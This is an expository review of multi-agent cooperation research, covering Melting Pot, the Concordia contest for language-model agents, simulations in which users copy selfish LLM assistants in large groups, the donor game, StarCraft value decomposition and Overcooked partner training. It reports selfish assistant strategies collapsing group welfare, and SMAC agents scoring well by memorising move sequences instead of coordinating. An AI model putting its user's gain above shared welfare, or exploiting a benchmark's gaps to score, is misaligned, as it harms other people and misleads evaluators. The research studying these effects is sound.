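The researchers used the agents trained on the common reward as cooperators and the others as defectors, and measured Schelling diagrams for all six worlds. In Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed. At least three agents had to cooperate before apples grew, and once enough did, another agent earned more by staying in the orchard. In Harvest, the motive was fear. An agent did better to cooperate if all the others did, but a single defector could ruin a patch for everyone. The notes of the language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax* pointed to the same motive.

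The method fails in Territory because the agents there never learned to work together, so they are poor examples of cooperators. Guo and colleagues still believe that Territory is a dilemma, but they cannot confirm it with their diagram.

### Melting Pot: adding strangers

The agents in all the groups so far had trained together, so they may have learned to cooperate in general or only to fit in with one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a test that can be used to distinguish the two, with about 85 test situations. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 250 situations across more than 50 worlds.

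Researchers may train a group in a world for as long as they like and by any method. For the test, they put some members of the group, called focal agents, into the same world with background agents they have never met. If the focal agents are the majority, this tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. Putting them in the minority often tests whether they can pick up the habits of the agents already there. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

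In Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup, the right behaviour depends heavily on the company:

- Four background agents always clean. The three focal agents should eat apples, because more cleaning would be wasted effort.
- Three background agents never clean. The four focal agents have to do all the work, although the newcomers will eat some of the apples.
- One background agent cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. The six focal agents can get its help, but only by starting first.

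An agent that never cleans does well in the first situation and badly in the second. A high score in just one of them is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cooperate.

Agapiou and colleagues trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning agent for a billion steps each, along with versions that shared their rewards. Overall, the reward-sharing agents scored lower than the selfish ones. But in Cleanup, only reward-sharing agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random. Reward-sharing agents also did best in the open version of Harvest and in worlds based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

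The researchers blame the usual difficulties of a shared reward, such as lazy agents and uncertainty about which agent earned the reward. The scoring may also penalize agents that are generous to strangers, because it leaves out what the background agents gain.

The scores also need care because Melting Pot rescales them so that 0 is the worst agent tested and 1 is the best. These are usually an agent that moves at random and a selfish agent trained directly on the test situation. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent looked good by comparison, even though none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate. In Cleanup with three free-riders, even the selfish agent trained on that situation did no better than random, which suggests that such agents struggle to discover that cleaning benefits them.

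### From Melting Pot to language models

In 2023, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a contest based on Melting Pot. The organisers chose it for its mixed motives, large populations and tests with new partners, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. *Melting Pot Contest*, the report on the event, describes the task as adapting cooperative skills to new partners in unforeseen situations.

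According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a score above 1 in the contest meant that a team's agents did better than the best of Melting Pot's baseline agents, and a score below 0 meant that they did worse than the worst. Like Melting Pot, the contest counted only the focal agents' rewards. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of the top twelve teams with those of their background partners, and cites the differences as a reason to use other measures as well. *Beyond the high score* estimates each entry's cooperative abilities from its results in situations with different demands.

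The Concordia contest, held at the same conference in 2024, applied the idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. The agents acted in text-only worlds, where a program called the game master decided the result of each attempted action. The organisers listed in advance the skills each world was meant to require.

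| World | Situation | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information and social networks |
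| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour dispute | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning today's pay | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and the steps it followed before acting. They could practise in public versions of the worlds, but the organisers judged the agents in 14 unseen situations with unfamiliar partners. As in Melting Pot, an agent's copies could be the majority or the minority. Most partners were open to cooperation, but a few were not, so an agent that trusted everyone would sometimes lose.

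The average score was 0.43, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each situation. Results were close to 90% of the maximum in one situation but far lower in most others. Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made baseline called the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues found that agents scored lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated ability to persuade, while the worst were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

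These estimates are less informative than they look, because some skills are required in only one world. In the organisers' list, only the reality show requires following conventions, and only the pub game requires coordination. A low score in either world may come from a missing skill or from something else that makes that world difficult.

Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice worlds than in the final test, so they may have tuned their code too closely to those worlds. The model sometimes lost track of its goal or failed to produce a relevant answer. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

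### Which cooperative outcome?

In most of these worlds it is fairly clear what cooperation looks like. In their 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues see this as a serious limitation. They point out that Gathering, Wolfpack and Coins each have a single cooperative outcome that all players can agree on. In Coins, for example, each player takes only its own colour. Real negotiations often have several outcomes that could fairly be called cooperative, and the parties prefer different ones.

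They illustrate this with a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the players equal payoffs. Both are Nash equilibria, and there are reasonable arguments for each. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to aim for the highest total and others to avoid inequality. The agents played the game repeatedly and punished any partner that departed from the outcome they were aiming for. The table shows average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

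| Pairing | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both aim for the highest total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both aim for the highest total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When an agent following one principle played an agent following the other, both got nothing, although each had been trained to cooperate. This problem does not appear in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation satisfies both principles there.

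Agents may develop incompatible expectations even if nobody builds them in. Stastny and colleagues also tried LOLA, a learning method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other learns. These agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with the partners they had trained with, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other training runs.

The problem resembles the game of left and right, where separately trained agents also clash, but it is harder to fix. An agent that doesn't care whether it goes left or right can adapt to its partner, but in Bach or Stravinsky, adapting means giving up its favourite concert. Stastny and colleagues considered a rule under which both agents announce which outcomes they would accept, and the program picks one at random from those acceptable to both. If there are none, the agents get a worse result, with payoffs of 1.0 and 0.3. An agent can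 always avoid this result by accepting both concerts, but a partner that accepts only its own favourite will then get it every time. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist on its favourite, and if both do, they get the worse result.

The objection applies less to Melting Pot, because in one of its worlds players want different things. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours, and can replant unripe berries in another colour. Half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. A player gets 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 point for any other.

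Each unripe berry's chance of ripening at a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. With 116 plants of each colour, about 0.2 berries ripen per step across the field while all are unripe. If all the plants are the same colour, about 0.6 berries ripen per step. If everyone ate an equal share, even players who prefer another colour would therefore earn more than in the mixed field. Each side would still rather have its own colour everywhere.

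Melting Pot tests this world in three situations. In one, four players who prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green, and the four do best to plant green too. In another, they join twelve that plant red, the colour they already prefer. In the third, fourteen focal players meet two background agents, and should stop them if they plant the wrong colour. In all three, one group heavily outnumbers the other, so a newcomer can easily tell which colour will win, whereas Stastny and colleagues' two concertgoers have no majority to follow.

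## Large groups, and populations where successful agents are copied

Few of the groups so far had more than a dozen members, but much larger numbers of AI systems already share some resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Richard Willis and colleagues, points to crawlers that collect training data for language models and have knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at providing what all their members want, unless members get a separate reward for contributing or are forced to contribute.

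Part of the reason is that a contributor gets a smaller share of the benefit in a larger group, as in the public goods game with a fixed multiplier. The reward for restraint shrinks in the same way. In Willis and colleagues' resource game, an agent can take 2 or 4 units from a full stock. If one agent takes 4 once while the others hold back, it gains 2 units immediately but loses some later, because the stock needs several rounds to recover. The later loss is about 0.7 units in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

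Free-riders are also harder to identify in a large group. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) discusses this for the donor game, in which a donor gives up c to provide a benefit b to a partner it may never meet again. Refusing to help partners known to have been stingy deters free-riding only if qb is greater than c, where q is the probability that a donor knows its partner's reputation. When b is twice c, q must be more than one half, and q is lower in larger populations.

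Retaliation is also harder to target in large groups. In a two-player game, an agent can answer a defection by defecting against the player responsible. In a public goods game with 64 players, it can only stop contributing, which also hurts 62 others who may have done nothing wrong.

### Strategies written in advance

Asking a language model for every move gets expensive with hundreds of agents, so Willis and colleagues asked for a whole strategy instead. They gave the model the rules of a game and told it to describe a strategy in words, with either a collective or a selfish attitude. They rotated four adjectives for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective. The same model then turned its description into a short program that chooses whether to cooperate based on earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per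 attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all.

The games are two-option versions of the public goods, collective-risk and resource games, and each lasts 20 rounds. In this collective-risk game, each contributor gives up 1 unit, and every player receives 2 units in a round if at least half the group contributes. In the resource game, an agent takes either a single or a double share of the stock. After each round, agents learn how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

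Fixing the strategy in advance has advantages besides lower cost. Developers can read a program before anyone uses it, and researchers can run it against every possible history of a short game. The method also separates a model's plan from its mistakes in reading a long record of moves. But a program can respond to other players only in ways the model foresaw, and it repeats any error in the plan for the whole game. The researchers threw out programs that crashed but kept those with bad logic. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, so unlike the GovSim fishers, they couldn't agree on a limit.

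The programs show that cooperation can be fragile in a large group. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical collective program for the public goods game contributes in the first round, then contributes only if at least half the group did so in the previous round. Its most typical selfish program starts by keeping its unit and contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row.

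In a group of 64 agents, with 32 running the collective program and 32 the selfish one, just enough agents contribute in the first round. The selfish agents contribute from the third round on, and the group makes 92.5% of all possible contributions over the whole game. With 31 collective and 33 selfish agents, the first round is one contributor short, no one contributes again, and the group makes 2.4% of all possible contributions.

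The change is less abrupt in real mixtures because the 512 strategies in a set differ. Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed among Claude's and GPT's strategies when around 40% were collective. Gemini's strategies did well even when all were selfish, apparently because its selfish strategies were much more likely to start by contributing.

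When collective strategies played only among themselves in the resource game, Claude's and GPT's achieved high welfare at every group size, but Gemini's reached only half of the attainable welfare in groups of 64. With at least some models, then, large groups can cooperate if every agent has the collective instruction. But users may prefer a selfish assistant if it earns more.

### Copying, step by step

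Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and attitude. Every generation has four steps:

1. **Play.** The simulation draws random groups until every assistant has played four games, then rescales each assistant's total payoff so that 0 is the least and 1 the most that a single agent could earn.
2. **Compare and copy.** Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random. If the other's payoff is higher by d, the user copies the other's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If it is lower, d is negative.
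3. **Mutate.** The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. **Draw a new strategy.** A user whose model or attitude has changed receives a random strategy from the matching set, because users can't see the program that another user's assistant runs.

Huynh and colleagues' simulation used the same kind of rule, but payoffs could differ by at most 1, and an advantage of 0.1 raised the probability of copying only from 50% to 52.5%. Users therefore often copied someone who earned less, and a small advantage mattered only because the process ran for 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. For each game, 0% welfare is the lowest total payoff a group could earn and 100% is the highest.

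| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, the welfare score equals the share of moves that were contributions, so agents in groups of 64 contributed about one time in 25. Over 20 rounds of the resource game, the large groups harvested about 2.4 times the full stock and the small groups about 9.6 times, out of a possible 10.5.

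The large groups' score of 23% in the collective-risk game overstates how well they cooperated, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%. Such a group earns its lowest total when 31 players contribute, one too few to succeed. In a group of four, nobody contributing scores 14%, so 57% does reflect successful cooperation. A single contribution is also more likely to matter in the smaller group. If every other player contributes with probability one half, one more contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four, but only 10% of the time in a group of 64.

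If users had copied each other at random, about half would have ended up with the collective attitude. Selection therefore favoured selfish assistants in five of the six cases, including two of the three with small groups. The exception was the resource game in groups of four, and even there the choice of model mattered more than the attitude. In that case, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and Gemini's strategies preserved the stock in small groups with either attitude.

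When copying depended more strongly on payoffs, 87% of users in that game ended up with selfish Gemini assistants, and welfare rose to 94%. In the public goods game, the same change lowered welfare in groups of four from 65% to 49%.

### Why small groups can rescue cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the collective attitude common in two of the small-group games. Selfish agents can earn more than cooperators in every mixed group but less on average across all groups, because groups with many cooperators earn more overall.

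| | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 4 contributors | 2 | – |
| Group with 1 contributor and 3 free-riders | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average over both groups | 1.7 | 1.5 |

In the second group, free-riders earn three times as much as its one contributor. But the other four contributors are in the first group, so contributors earn more on average than free-riders, and users who copy high earners will tend to copy contributors.

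This example depends on a division that happens to favor contributors. Averaged over all the ways to split these eight agents into two groups of four, contributors would earn about 1.36 and free-riders 2.07. In a single round, random grouping can't make contributing more profitable on average than free-riding, because each contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by half a unit whatever the others do.

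The result changes when the game is repeated and collective agents contribute in the first round, then continue only as long as everyone else in the group does. Over 20 rounds, four such agents earn 40 units each. If a free-rider replaces one of them, contributions stop after the first round, and the free-rider earns 21.5 units while the other three earn 20.5 each. The free-rider earns more than the other three, but little more than half of what members of a fully cooperative group earn.

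In random groups of four, these collective agents earn more than free-riders on average once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they must make up about 95%, because a single free-rider ends cooperation for the whole group. A more forgiving rule would let a large group keep cooperating despite a few free-riders, but each free-rider would then earn almost a full unit more per round than a contributor.

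One robustness check suggests that average payoffs mattered more than lucky groupings. Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which evens out luck in the draw. Welfare in the small groups hardly changed, falling from 65% to 63% in the public goods game. If lucky groupings had sustained cooperation, welfare should have fallen more.

### Passing on advice in the donor game

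Users in that simulation copy only a model and an attitude, whereas agents in Vallinder and Hughes' earlier experiment passed on the strategies themselves. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds of the donor game, never meeting the same partner twice. A donor could give any amount, and its partner received double. Before deciding, the donor saw what its partner had last given to another agent, what that agent had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

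Vallinder and Hughes ran populations of agents for ten generations, five times with each of three models that have since been superseded. The six richest agents in each generation survived to the next, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice before writing their own.

- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents became much more cooperative in three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation had given 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.
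- With GPT-4o, agents' final resources declined over the generations in all five runs, although the change was tiny in absolute terms.
- With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then crashed.

The difference in Claude's starting donations suggests a threshold below which cooperation can't grow, though five runs are too few to establish one. When donors could see only one step back in others' behaviour, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini.

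A second version let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Claude's agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters, yet their final resources rose on average. Gemini's agents did it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

Copying successful agents may not explain why Claude's groups became more cooperative. Vallinder and Hughes point out that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it, donations will rise even if survivors are chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition, without selection, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting in its own experiment.

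Findings on newer models are mixed. The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, from February 2026, reported that recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The May version doesn't repeat this claim. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma and found that selection favoured cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. These results may be compatible, since an agent with only one opponent can retaliate directly.

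### When groups compete

Groups of agents can also compete with each other, for example when companies each run a team of agents. Tonini and Galke (2025) had language-model agents play a large prisoner's dilemma tournament based on the theory of super-additive cooperation, which holds that repeated meetings and competition between groups support cooperation when they occur together. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes the results as evidence that both conditions are essential for keeping language-model agents cooperative. It also cites an experiment, however, in which competition for survival made agents in a debate too competitive and worse at the task.

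Competition between groups favours cooperation only if cooperative groups are better competitors. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), groups play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, so the less cooperative of two groups always earns more. If any group can meet any other, cooperation dies out even when selfish agents have no advantage within their groups. Cooperation has a better chance in contests where the group with the larger total payoff wins.

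The outcome also depends on whom agents copy. In the example with eight agents, an agent in the mixed group becomes a free-rider if it copies that group's highest earner, but a contributor if it copies a member of the richest group. *When groups attract* (2026) compared copying successful individuals, copying successful groups, and a rule that takes both into account. On average, six language models rated the combined rule highest.

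### From simulated users to real ones

Willis and colleagues present their simulation as a guide to where copying could lead, and don't predict whether or how fast a real population would get there. A generation in the simulation doesn't correspond to any number of days. The main result is fairly robust within the simulation, because at all three strengths of selection they tried, most users in groups of 64 ended up with selfish assistants in all three games. It is therefore risky to rely on users' choices alone to make large, anonymous groups of assistants cooperate.

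Real users differ from the simulated ones in ways that could slow the process. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and it gives users accurate information about how much others earn. It also leaves out communication, reputations and rules that users might adopt once things go badly. The fishery experiments suggest that communication can help a great deal, though they used groups of only five agents.

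Even a user who wants a cooperative assistant may not get one, because small differences in wording matter. When asked for a "collective" strategy in the resource game, each model wrote strategies that were closer to its selfish ones than to those it wrote for the other three collective adjectives.

The simulation does not reliably predict which product would win. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish version took 80% of users in the collective-risk game with groups of 64, but Claude's selfish version was the most common in the resource game. Huynh and colleagues, using other models, found that the winner could change with population size even though group size stayed at six. Population size and group size can also have opposite effects on cooperation. In repeated two-player games, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) found that larger populations were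 always better for cooperation.

Results for groups of intermediate size may not fall between those for groups of 4 and 64. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that, in a coordination game, where free-riding isn't an issue, group size affected language models' behaviour non-linearly, and the effect differed between models. Above a critical size, the groups' behaviour became predictable from equations. If dilemmas have a similar critical size, a successful pilot with a few dozen assistants might not show how several hundred would behave.

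## StarCraft and Overcooked: sharing one reward and meeting new partners

Agents in a team game share one reward, so they do not have the conflicts of interest found in social dilemmas. Each agent still has to learn which of its actions help the team and predict what its teammates will do. Researchers have studied the first problem largely with battles from the video game StarCraft II, and the second with the cooking game Overcooked.

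In StarCraft II, one player normally commands a whole army. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, assigns each unit to a separate agent. An agent sees only what is near its unit and cannot send messages, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. All agents receive one team reward, which depends on the damage they do as well as on winning. They have to learn tactics such as focus fire, in which all units attack one enemy at a time until it dies. On one of the 14 maps, six units face 24 enemies and have to block a narrow corridor so that the enemies can't surround them.

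### Who earned the reward?

The credit assignment problem can arise with just two agents. Suppose only unit A is close enough to shoot. The team gets 10 points when A fires and nothing when A reloads. Unit B can't see A, and whether B stays or moves doesn't affect the fight. After eight steps, B might have the following record.

| | Steps in which A fired | Steps in which A reloaded | Average team reward |
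|---|---|---|---|
| B stayed | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| B moved | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

If B learns only from its own actions and the team reward, staying looks 5 points better than moving. This is what Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call a spurious reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). With many more steps, the two averages would even out if A's firing were unrelated to B's choice. But A is also learning, so its behaviour keeps changing while B collects its averages.

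Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy agent problem with a football team that has one good scorer and one weak one. If the good player scores with 40% of shots and the weak one with 10%, the team scores 0.3 fewer goals on average each time the weak player shoots instead of passing. The weak player therefore learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. The researchers found such lazy agents even when they trained two players as a single agent with two bodies.

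One remedy, the difference reward, gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had done nothing. In the StarCraft example, A gets 10 for firing and B always gets 0, which correctly credits each agent. However, working out what the team would have received requires knowledge of the whole system that is often unavailable.

### Splitting the team's value

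Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, learns the split from experience. It estimates the value of the team's actions, meaning the total discounted reward that should follow from them, as a sum with one term for each agent:

Q_total = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and aᵢ is the action it is considering. Training adjusts all the terms together until their sum matches the team's reward. In the eight steps above, the sum matches the reward at every step if A's firing is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0. B's lucky streak no longer misleads it, because A's term already accounts for the points.

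After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. The sum is highest when every term is, so these separate choices also give the best joint action according to the estimate. The agents therefore need one another's information during training but not during play, which researchers call centralised training with decentralised execution.

A sum can't describe actions that work only in combination. Suppose that an enemy dies, for 10 points, only if A and B both fire at it. A's shot is then worth 10 if B fires and 0 if B doesn't, but in a sum it has to add the same amount in both cases. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more flexible method called QMIX:

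Q_total = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), where ∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The function f is a neural network that takes in the full state s of the battle, which is available only in training. The condition on the right, called monotonicity, means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. This ensures that agents choosing separately still arrive at the joint action the network rates highest. The network can now represent the enemy that dies only under joint fire, for example by taking the lower of the two agents' values. Rashid and colleagues report that QMIX outperformed VDN on SMAC, with considerable gains on the harder maps.

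Monotonicity has a price, because each agent's actions must keep the same order of merit whatever its teammates do. Consider a shared-reward version of the stag hunt:

| Team reward | B attacks | B retreats |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 10 | −10 |
| A retreats | −10 | 0 |

A should attack if B attacks and retreat if B retreats, and no monotonic function can represent both facts. With VDN, each action's value reflects its average result over the partner's actions in training. If B attacks with probability q, attacking brings 20q − 10 on average and retreating brings −10q, so A learns to attack only if q is above one third. Two agents that start out cautious can both settle on retreating and earn 0 instead of 10, even though they share the same reward. QMIX can fail in a similar way. Rashid and colleagues cite work showing that its monotonicity restriction can keep agents from learning the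 best policy, and that more random exploration makes this worse.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) studies a version of QMIX without the monotonicity restriction. This version can represent any table, but its design no longer guarantees that the agents' separate choices form the best joint action.

The restriction seems to do little harm in StarCraft battles. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method designed to overcome the weakness won about as often as QMIX on the updated version of SMAC. The paper's explanation is that the rewards in these battles are nearly monotonic. Good results in StarCraft are therefore weak evidence that a method can learn a plan that backfires unless everyone joins in.

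### Winning without looking

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this success depended on what the agents saw. They trained agents that received only their own identity number and the number of steps since the battle began, so the agents couldn't see enemies, teammates or anyone's health.

The blind agents did worse overall, but they learned a good policy on all but four maps with at least one of two training methods. On several maps they did as well as agents with normal sight. They could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and replaying it, because each map always started with the same units in the same positions and the battles involved little chance.

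Such a sequence may well include focus fire, so in a sense the agents act together. But they aren't responding to one another or to the enemy, and a high score doesn't show that they could coordinate if the battle went unexpectedly.

Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes the unit types and starting positions for every battle and gives each type of unit more realistic sight and attack ranges. Blind agents failed on every map. Agents with normal sight, trained with either QMIX or MAPPO (which trains the agents' policies directly), won roughly half of the battles between equal armies and very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

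Newer methods do better, but the random battles remain hard for the methods that had nearly mastered the old maps. *MAGIC* (2026) reports the win rates below, including those of its own method. The second column comes from Ellis and colleagues' tests.

| Map | Could blind agents learn it? | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3s5z | Yes, as well as sighted ones | 92.4% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
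| SMAC, 5m_vs_6m | No | 78.5% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| SMAC, corridor | No | 48.2% | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| SMACv2, five Protoss units a side | No | 36.8% | 47.5% | 66.5% |

This is only one of SMACv2's 15 maps, and it isn't one of the hardest, because the two armies are equal. *MASTARS* (2026), which used QMIX to record SMACv2 battles as training data, likewise found that its win rates stayed well below a near-expert player's. But win rates may understate what some methods have learned, because agents are trained to maximise reward, and *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* found that earning more reward on SMACv2 did not always mean winning more battles.

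Randomness alone doesn't force agents to share information, because nearby teammates see much the same thing. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which six agents fight five enemies, and only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. Teams came close to solving some maps when every agent could see all the enemies in its range, but struggled when only the spotter could. Giving each of the other agents a 50% chance of seeing the enemy hardly helped. The agents can't send messages, so a spotter would have to reveal a target through its movements and attacks.

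### Two cooks in one kitchen

In all these battles, agents fight alongside the teammates they trained with. Overcooked became the usual game for testing agents with new partners after Micah Carroll and colleagues turned it into a research environment in 2019. Two cooks work in a small kitchen. Under the rules described in *VS-Bench* (2025), they put three onions into a pot one at a time, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward, often 20 points.

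Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so they have no private information to exchange, but they can still get in each other's way. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the cooks have to circulate in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the cooks, and they have to pass ingredients and dishes across it.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained reinforcement-learning agents with that model as their partner. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) reports that this made the agents more robust when they played with people, but required a lot of expensive human data.

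It didn't make them reliable partners either. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, some trained by self-play and some with the human imitation. They used the simplest kitchen, where either cook can do every step. When the human player did something unusual, such as leaving dishes on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had the skills to make more soup.

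### Training with varied partners

If an agent fails because its training partner always behaved in the same way, a more varied set of partners should help. DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, fictitious co-play, in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Train several agents independently by self-play.
2. Save copies of each agent at different stages of its training, so that the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones.
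3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from the collection.

The method needs no recordings of people. Its goal is a form of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with teammates it has never trained with.

Ahmad and colleagues compared their own method with a baseline, fictitious co-play. In their method, an agent learns several distinct routines and chooses among them based on its partner's behavior. They trained both on the same 16 partners. The table gives average team rewards with new artificial agents, an agent trained to imitate people's play, and 24 people. They didn't test fictitious co-play with people.

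| Layout | Fictitious co-play, new agents | Fictitious co-play, imitation | New method, new agents | New method, imitation | New method, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 | 119 | 173 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 | 80 | 141 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 | 79 | 115 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 51 | 38 | 60 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 | 31 | 44 | 35 | 35 |

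Both methods used the same varied partners, so the difference between their results reflects how an agent uses that variety and doesn't measure the value of variety itself. When playing with people, the new method scored 30 to 75% higher than an earlier method that also learns separate routines. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how much these scores with people varied, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

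The last two columns show why an imitation shouldn't be treated as a substitute for people. The agent scored far higher with people than with the imitation in Asymmetric Advantages, but far lower in Coordination Ring. A difference in game length couldn't explain both results, because it would have shifted all the scores in the same direction.

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible plans?

Agents may fail with new partners because their plans are incompatible, as in the game of left and right, or because one agent faces a situation it never saw in training. Gessler and colleagues use a small guessing game to distinguish these explanations.

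Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one with an even number and one with an odd number. The animal determines whether the even or the odd bulb lights up, whichever button Alice pressed. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything, because Bob can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is even or odd. Yet pairs trained by self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs his own Alice used and guessed badly when another Alice pressed a different button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

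To find out how much of the failure in Overcooked had the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in the usual way and another ten from more varied starting points. For the second group, they repeatedly had the agents play in all pairings, saved every tenth state of the kitchen, and started later training games from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with itself, so different agents had no chance to develop a shared convention.

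| Layout | Usual training, self-play | Usual training, cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

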